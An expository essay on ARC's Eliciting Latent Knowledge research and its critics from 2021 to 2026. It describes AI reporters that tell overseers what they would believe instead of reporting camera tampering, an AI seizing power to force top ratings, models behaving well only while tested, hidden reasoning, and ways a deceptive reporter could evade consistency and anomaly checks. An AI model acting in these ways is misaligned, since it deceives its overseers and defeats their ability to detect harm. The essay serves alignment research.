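The ELK report explains why iterated amplification is not enough, but it reaches that conclusion by improving the training labels in stages. The June post may therefore be a less direct link between amplification and ELK than it appears.

It starts with a trusted person who operates the vault and tries to fool the people watching. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that somebody could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. Labels from the operator would penalise a reporter that imitates the observer. But a better human simulator that checked for all 100 flaws would pass every test and still miss an attack based on facts about transistors that no human knows.

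The next step is to have AI helpers teach people those facts. Christiano and colleagues assume that the helpers are honest and that debate (in which AIs argue before a human judge), amplification and similar methods work as well as anyone could hope. They object that the predictor learns by gradient descent (the repeated small adjustments that train a neural network), which may find useful patterns far more efficiently than any process that people can follow. For example, a network that predicts how a protein folds may take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why. If the helpers cannot teach people everything the predictor knows with similar resources, a reporter can learn to simulate these better-informed people and still miss some tampering.

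This objection depends on two demanding standards: a solution must work in the worst case and add little to the cost of training. Christiano and colleagues conceded that someone might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. They also described a more optimistic view, which their argument does not refute, that amplification and similar methods only have to keep weaker AIs safe until those AIs can help with alignment.

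Imitative generalization might close that gap, but the best model it could find may not contain anything recognisable as a diamond. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving people the code that simulates our universe. People could run the code, but they would still need to find themselves in it. They might quickly recognise the right match once they saw it, and perhaps use that to train a reporter. But nobody knew how to describe this process for an arbitrary model, so the researchers again had to look for the correct translation.

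Christiano and colleagues still use amplification and imitative generalization in their overall plan. Suppose the most efficient way to train a very intelligent AI is to reward it for making delicious cakes. Left alone, it might seize power and force everyone to give its cakes top marks. The plan would use imitative generalization and amplification to obtain the knowledge that such an AI would have learned, and ELK to translate that knowledge into human concepts. People with AI assistance would then use the translation to score possible futures, and those scores would be used to train a different AI. After looking for hard cases in each step, they thought much of the difficulty was in the translation.

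Christiano himself came to the problem by considering a more ominous possibility, that training would produce a competent consequentialist, an AI that chooses actions for their consequences. He told Filan that he wanted to keep such an AI's knowledge and discard its goals. If its knowledge is a list of statements, for example, people could use the statements without the final step that picks whichever action gets a reward button pressed. But if the AI models the world as atoms, it can find the action that leaves the fewest atoms in a room, and has no direct way to look for one that makes people happy. It can still predict when people on camera will say they are happy, so a search for actions that make people happy may instead find one that produces a convincing video of them saying so.

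Calling the post a bridge is therefore only half right. Christiano reached the mismatch through imitative generalization, which he had tested in March on a world model made of atoms. The June post started from the naive training strategy and mentioned amplification only briefly, while discussing better observations. Its main contribution to the ELK report was the contrast between two ways of answering and the argument that the wrong one might be simpler.

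### Penalties for the human simulator

Because better labels were not enough, Christiano and colleagues looked for regularizers, extra training terms that penalise a reporter for how it works, in addition to the penalty for wrong answers. They had already found that penalising complexity fails when the predictor is large.

A penalty on computation time is more promising. A human simulator has to reason through the human's model to answer even one question, while a translator may reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. However, in a predictor with 10^13 variables, even looking up an answer could be slow. The training questions might also never be hard enough to slow the human simulator down. A question about an encrypted message would be hard, but it could be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues left open whether carefully chosen questions could make the penalty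 favor honest answers.

They also considered penalizing the reporter for all the computation the predictor does before the reporter can answer. Suppose a robber hides a theft behind a fake screen that later rips. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone, while a human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether people will see the rip. But suppose a more careful robber hacks the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Then what people will believe is settled before the theft is. A bad reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as the predictor has computed either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so.

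Another idea was to penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might find the diamond by comparing that predictor's 38th and 187th variables, a rule that would produce nonsense with another predictor. A human simulator works with any predictor that represents video in the same way, so the penalty would apply to it. But it could avoid the penalty by memorising its own predictor and outputting nonsense when given any other. This takes few extra bits if the predictor is simple to describe, as a model of countless atoms obeying a few laws might be.

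The June idea of comparing nearby situations became a search for inconsistencies across inputs, including ones subtler than a sudden jump between similar scenes. Suppose a harmless-looking pattern of memory use helps to corrupt the camera. When it occurs, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to a successful defence of the diamond, while people assign 1% to each. The predictor therefore gives the diamond about a 50% chance of looking safe. A human simulator uses the same total but splits it evenly between the two explanations, about 25% each. It almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the picture, whereas independent events with those probabilities would occur together about 6% of the time.

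A bad reporter could learn to hide this pattern, but it would have to determine whether people overestimate or underestimate the chance that the diamond will look safe. Running the whole predictor repeatedly to find out would take a lot of computation, but a model only twice the size of the human's might be enough to reveal the error. If the predictor is 10^12 times the size of the human's model, cheating this way could still take less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues described this argument as far from conclusive and thought that a better consistency check might exist.

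They were most excited about studying the reasons a reporter's answers are consistent. If a diamond is in the room after ten minutes, it will probably still be there after eleven. A direct translator's answers should fit this expectation because something in the predictor links the two facts, perhaps just a strong connection between two neurons. A human simulator's answers fit because the simulator searches for stories that people would find consistent. Training could favour simple reasons, or reasons that come from the predictor rather than the reporter. But nobody could yet say exactly what a "reason" was or how to find one inside a network, and Christiano told Filan that none of the early candidates quite worked.

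The May algorithm also returned in a new form. A reporter might specify only that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the earth's mantle, rather than specify a full test for them, and then search the predictor for something that fits. This could take fewer bits than simulating a person who knows many other facts about diamonds. But the search could return the human simulator unless some simple restriction ruled it out, and it was unclear whether one existed.

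If Christiano and colleagues had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and distrust a plan if any reporter reported tampering. They would also use debate and amplification to improve the labels as much as possible. They thought this approach might work for straightforward cases, but would almost certainly fail for large models that run their own learning or optimisation processes.

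ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, published soon after the report, described ELK as unsolved in the worst case. ARC could still describe how every training strategy it had thought of might fail. But Christiano and colleagues were encouraged that several of their methods could handle the simplest version of the human simulator, which they had first expected to be the core of the problem. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change their picture, though his co-authors' views differed. The team also did not know how much solving the mismatch problem would achieve, and said it might be 50% or only 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

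## How the work was judged after 2021

### The prize

In January and February 2022, ARC offered prizes for algorithms that would elicit latent knowledge. It first judged the earliest entries, which were 30 distinct proposals from 25 people. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists eight people who shared $70,000. ARC received 197 proposals in all and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

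The prizes did not produce a solution. After the first round, ARC said it would publish summaries of the proposals and counterexamples to them, and in November 2022 it was still looking for a method that worked. One commenter on the prize announcement had suggested forcing the AI's concepts to stay compatible with people's, so that no mismatch would arise. ARC thought its existing counterexamples broadly covered this idea.

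### Explanations instead of translations

ARC's next attempt grew out of the approach it had found most promising in the report, which was to study why a reporter's answers are consistent. Within a year, this work took up almost all of ARC's research. Christiano (2022), in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, described joint work with Mark Xu on a method that does not train a reporter to translate.

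The method starts with scenes in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and does. Researchers look for an explanation of why the predictor, given its weights and these inputs, keeps forecasting an undisturbed diamond. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. Researchers then check whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast in a new scene. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture doesn't change, but the atoms have moved and the explanation no longer applies. Even a perfect replica would fail the check, because the atoms normally stay in place only because small fluctuations can't disturb them, and swapping the whole diamond is a very large disturbance.

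With this approach, nobody has to specify the correspondence c, so the comparison at the centre of the June 2021 post, whether c takes more bits than imitating a person, no longer matters. "The diamond is safe" refers to whatever normally makes the diamond appear on camera. But somebody has to define "explanation" and then find one inside a large network.

A real predictor may rely on many reasons, and a few of the training scenes may contain tampering. Christiano therefore chose a small number ε, larger than the share of scenes in which tampering explains the picture. He called a set of reasons "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the training scenes. A new forecast is suspicious if at least one plausibly good set fails to account for it.

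Suppose the diamond appeared safe in 90% of the scenes because nobody tried to steal it, in 9.95% because a guard stopped the thief, and in 0.05% because of tampering. Let ε be 0.1%. Without tampering, the remaining reasons still cover 99.95% of the scenes, so a forecast that depends on tampering triggers the alarm. Without the guard, the remaining reasons cover only 90.05%, which is too little, so every plausibly good set must include the guard, and a forecast that depends on the guard passes.

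If the AI invents a defence that never occurred in training, a plausibly good set can leave it out without penalty, so the new defence looks just as suspicious as tampering. Christiano considered this a severe problem. Vaniver, commenting on the forum copy of the post, thought that in the typical important case people would want things done for unusual reasons.

Christiano's proposed repair adds a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. The camera and the plate agree after a successful defence because the diamond is there, and after a theft because the thief has faked both. In training, their agreement almost always comes from the diamond. The revised check looks for an explanation that covers each reading separately, then tests whether that explanation must also account for their agreement. A new defence should pass this check, and tampering should fail it. Christiano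 had mostly set this idea aside until he knew how explanations would work in detail, so Vaniver's objection still applied to the method ARC actually had. The objection matters less if the aim is only to catch an AI that behaves well in training and turns on people later, since people could then examine every unfamiliar case that the check flagged.

ARC wanted explanations to be heuristic arguments rather than proofs. In a heuristic argument, one assumes that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection. An example is the usual argument that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two). Primes thin out at a known rate, and if a number being prime had little bearing on whether the number two above it is prime, there would be infinitely many twin primes. Mathematicians have long found such arguments convincing, but nobody had written down general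 rules for them.

### Where ARC says the problem stands

In late 2022, ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided its plan into three steps: formally define "explanation", find explanations for a model's important behaviours, and check whether a particular case happens because of a given explanation. ARC expected significant progress on the first and third steps within six months. It saw the second as the main technical risk because it had no simple story about why finding explanations should be possible.

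Two years after the prize, Jacob Hilton's overview *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) described ELK as one of ARC's two central problems, the other being to keep a model aligned in unfamiliar situations. ARC had dropped most of the approaches in the ELK report. It still favoured anomaly detection as a route to ELK, but its method for measuring the quality of an explanation remained informal and lacked many details.

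In 2025 ARC reorganised its work around a more concrete goal. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) proposed to predict a network's outputs more accurately than one could by running it on random inputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Michael Winer, 2026) illustrated the difference between the two approaches with an example. Each number below 2^30 scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose 60 of the 100 numbers checked score +1. Sampling assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones, so it gives an estimate of 0.2. ARC's kind of estimator starts from the presumption that the scores are balanced and unrelated to one another, so the 100 results change its estimate only from 0 to 20/2^30, or about 0.00000002.

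The same caution makes sense for an AI that may be behaving well only because somebody is testing it. ARC's first results are a long way from that case. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, reported a method that estimates the average output of a wide, randomly initialised network more accurately than sampling, without running the network. Such a network has not learned anything, so it has no knowledge to elicit. Hilton compared this result to part of the base case of a proof by induction and expected trained networks to be much harder.

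In June 2026, Winer listed anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan. Speaking only for himself, he wrote that nobody had turned the hope behind it into a well-defined conjecture. He could not explain how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could, though many of his colleagues were still optimistic. He also wrote that an AI must learn to make the world good rather than make its user think it is good, which is close to the 2021 problem. But he discussed this under the question of what to align an AI to, which he considered the most neglected part of the agenda.

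Christiano returned to ARC as executive director that summer. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. These goals include automatically finding explanations for trained networks and using those explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot. He thought it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gave less than even odds to a second assumption, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon by training. He still believed that explanations could help define training objectives in terms of the causes of what people observe, but ARC had not spent much time on this recently.

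The earlier forecasts have a mixed record. In December 2021 Christiano gave a 25% chance of major progress within a year. ARC did change its approach in that year, but the new approach relied on a notion of explanation that ARC could not yet define. That counts as a miss, although the forecast had made a miss more likely than not. ARC's six-month forecast did worse. More than three years later, the check still had no precise formulation, and the progress ARC reported in 2025 and 2026 was on estimating outputs. The estimate of perhaps 50% that a worst-case solution exists is still unresolved, because failing to find a solution does not show that none exists. The 10% figure from 2026 is not a revision of that estimate, since it concerns a broader programme with a deadline.

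### Objections and replies

ARC warned that its worst-case standard might completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models, but defended it as a way to consider many ideas quickly. It also said that the failures it described might or might not come up in practice. In November 2022, Christiano wrote that existing models did not pose hard instances of ELK, so he recommended that experimenters work on anomaly detection first.

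This is a large concession, because the standard includes no estimate of how common the failures are. *Returning to ARC* contains a rough substitute, Christiano's guess of a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He presented ARC's work as a backup for that case. But his guess covers every kind of breakdown, not just those caused by mismatched concepts.

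Early defenders made a more modest case. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, written during the prize, recommended the problem partly because newcomers could contribute a single move and countermove without much background. It also said that, in such a young field, ELK was an important enough part of alignment to be worth learning about. Ease of entry is a good reason to run a contest, but it doesn't show whether real AIs will imitate people instead of answering honestly.

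The most detailed criticism came from David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he argued that some of a network's behaviour cannot be explained from the network alone. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because a man of that name became president, and the explanation has to accept this as a brute fact about the data. But if researchers may accept brute facts, they could also accept "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" as one, without explaining the behaviour they were worried about.

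Matolcsi also worried that the search for explanations could waste effort. A model might encode that apples fall and that the moon orbits the earth without encoding that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations could use all its resources rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that plans to deceive people. ARC would need to reward explanations exactly as deep as the model's own representation, and Matolcsi doubted that this even made sense.

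One commenter replied that ordinary training already solves a similar problem, since a network learns to memorise some facts and compress others into a theory without being told which are which. If the search for explanations mirrored training closely enough, it would accept as brute facts only what the model had learned as brute facts. Matolcsi answered that training succeeds by favouring simple models that fit the data, and that this preference does not rule out scheming. The search would have to expose a scheme even when doing so made nothing simpler and did not help explain the model's performance. The June 2021 argument had met much the same obstacle, since a preference for simplicity did not protect against the wrong policy there either.

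An ARC researcher first replied that a formal framework for explaining networks would be valuable even if the larger plan failed. After further discussion, the researcher conceded that any realistic use in alignment would have to deal with brute facts, because any model worth worrying about has learned from real data.

A fuller reply came in 2026 from someone who had recently returned to ARC. In 2025 ARC had expected to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess. It now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system and to accept unexplained facts only about data from outside the system. It prefers simple facts, such as "Obama" following "Barack", to ones like "this model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC also no longer plans to divide a budget among behaviours, and instead hopes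 to learn one explanation, roughly as large as the network, that helps answer any typical question about the network.

Matolcsi had asked for a principled reason not to accept good behaviour as a brute fact, and the reply gives one. It does so by making the first step much harder, as its author acknowledged. ARC can now fail in a way everyone would recognise, for example if it cannot explain a network that works entirely inside a Python interpreter.

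Matolcsi's last concern was about AIs that delegate. People explain why there is food on supermarket shelves by saying that competent staff want it there, without knowing the details. If an AI hires people or builds a second AI to guard the diamond, the explanation for what the cameras show may likewise stop at "they were competent and wanted the cameras to show a diamond", which is true of both honest guards and people who tamper with the cameras. The 2026 reply accepted this. ARC's methods would help align the first AI, and that AI would then face the same alignment problem as its makers.

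In a long comment on Hilton's overview, another critic liked the study of heuristic arguments but saw no evidence that a theory built from assumptions of independence should underlie the rest of the programme. The critic compared ARC to someone who finds cellular automata interesting and concludes that all of physics must rest on them. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique it had received since it began working on heuristic explanations, and did not claim to refute it fully. It said that it had become less attached to any particular formalism, and that interpretability research based on human-readable accounts of networks had so far rarely beaten simple baselines on practical tasks. The latter point is a fair criticism of the alternatives, but it is not evidence for ARC's own approach.

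### Tests on trained models, and a theorem

A direct test of the June 2021 argument would need a model whose concepts differ from people's, and a situation where imitating people is easier to learn than translating. Christiano's suggested experiments did not meet the second condition. In one, a robot moves around a grid with rocks, two cameras and a diamond on a pressure plate. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. A model learns to predict the sensor readings, and researchers try to distinguish scenes with a real diamond from scenes where other objects produce the same readings. Christiano expected this to be a fairly easy instance of ELK, because there was little reason for imitating people to be easier to learn there. He thought training a classifier on labelled scenes should work, and that the interesting challenge was to distinguish the scenes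 by detecting anomalies.

Other researchers have tried that on language models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) used models trained to answer wrongly under certain conditions. The researchers built detectors from the models' internal features to flag test cases that differed substantially from the training cases, trying many combinations of features and scoring rules. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but none worked on all of them. The researchers thought the technique might suit low-stakes uses but needed more work before high-stakes use.

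This problem is easier than the one Christiano posed in 2021 because the experimenters chose the quirks themselves, in terms they understood, so they always knew which answers were wrong and why. The uneven results are still discouraging for anomaly detection, since a method that misses some planted errors is unlikely to reliably catch tampering that nobody has imagined.

ARC's own experiments on trained models tested a different use of explanations, estimating how often a model produces a very rare output. According to Hilton's overview, ARC compared methods on small language models, and the one inspired by heuristic arguments beat plain sampling but not red-teaming, which searches for inputs that trigger the rare output. The experiment did not test either kind of reporter.

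In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that researchers at the AI company Anthropic were increasingly concerned about thinking that models do not put into words. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was thinking when it acted, so the interpretability team now focuses more on monitoring internal activations directly. Hidden reasoning makes it more important to find out what a model knows, but it is not evidence that a model trained to report its knowledge would imitate people instead.

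*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a popular account on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared the choice between honesty and imitation to a coin flip when every training answer is correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) later formalized this ambiguity as a theorem, using causal influence diagrams, which show how events, an AI's decisions and its rewards depend on one another.

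Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. Every label in training is right, but some programs outside the training set contain flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. An AI that judges the code and an AI that predicts the engineer's verdict earn the same reward in training, then disagree about the subtle flaws. Friedl and colleagues proved that if a training method doesn't favour any of the AIs that perform optimally in training, it may produce the one that predicts the verdict. They also proved that if the engineer makes labelling mistakes that an AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs optimally in training predicts the engineer's verdict. This second result confirms Christiano's May 2021 worry about labelling errors in their idealised setting.

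The theorem for perfect labels shows that honesty is not guaranteed, but not how likely it is. Its proof does not involve simplicity. Real training favours some models over others that fit the data equally well, and the June post was an argument about which ones it favours. The theorem would also not apply to a method that favoured honest AIs for some reason other than their performance, which is what ARC's penalties for the human simulator were meant to do.

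Friedl and colleagues also assumed that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the ambiguity arises even without the mismatch that Christiano studied. They left the mismatch to future work and noted that it may make honesty hard even to define, because it is unclear what an honest answer would be when a question refers to something with no counterpart in the AI's world-model.
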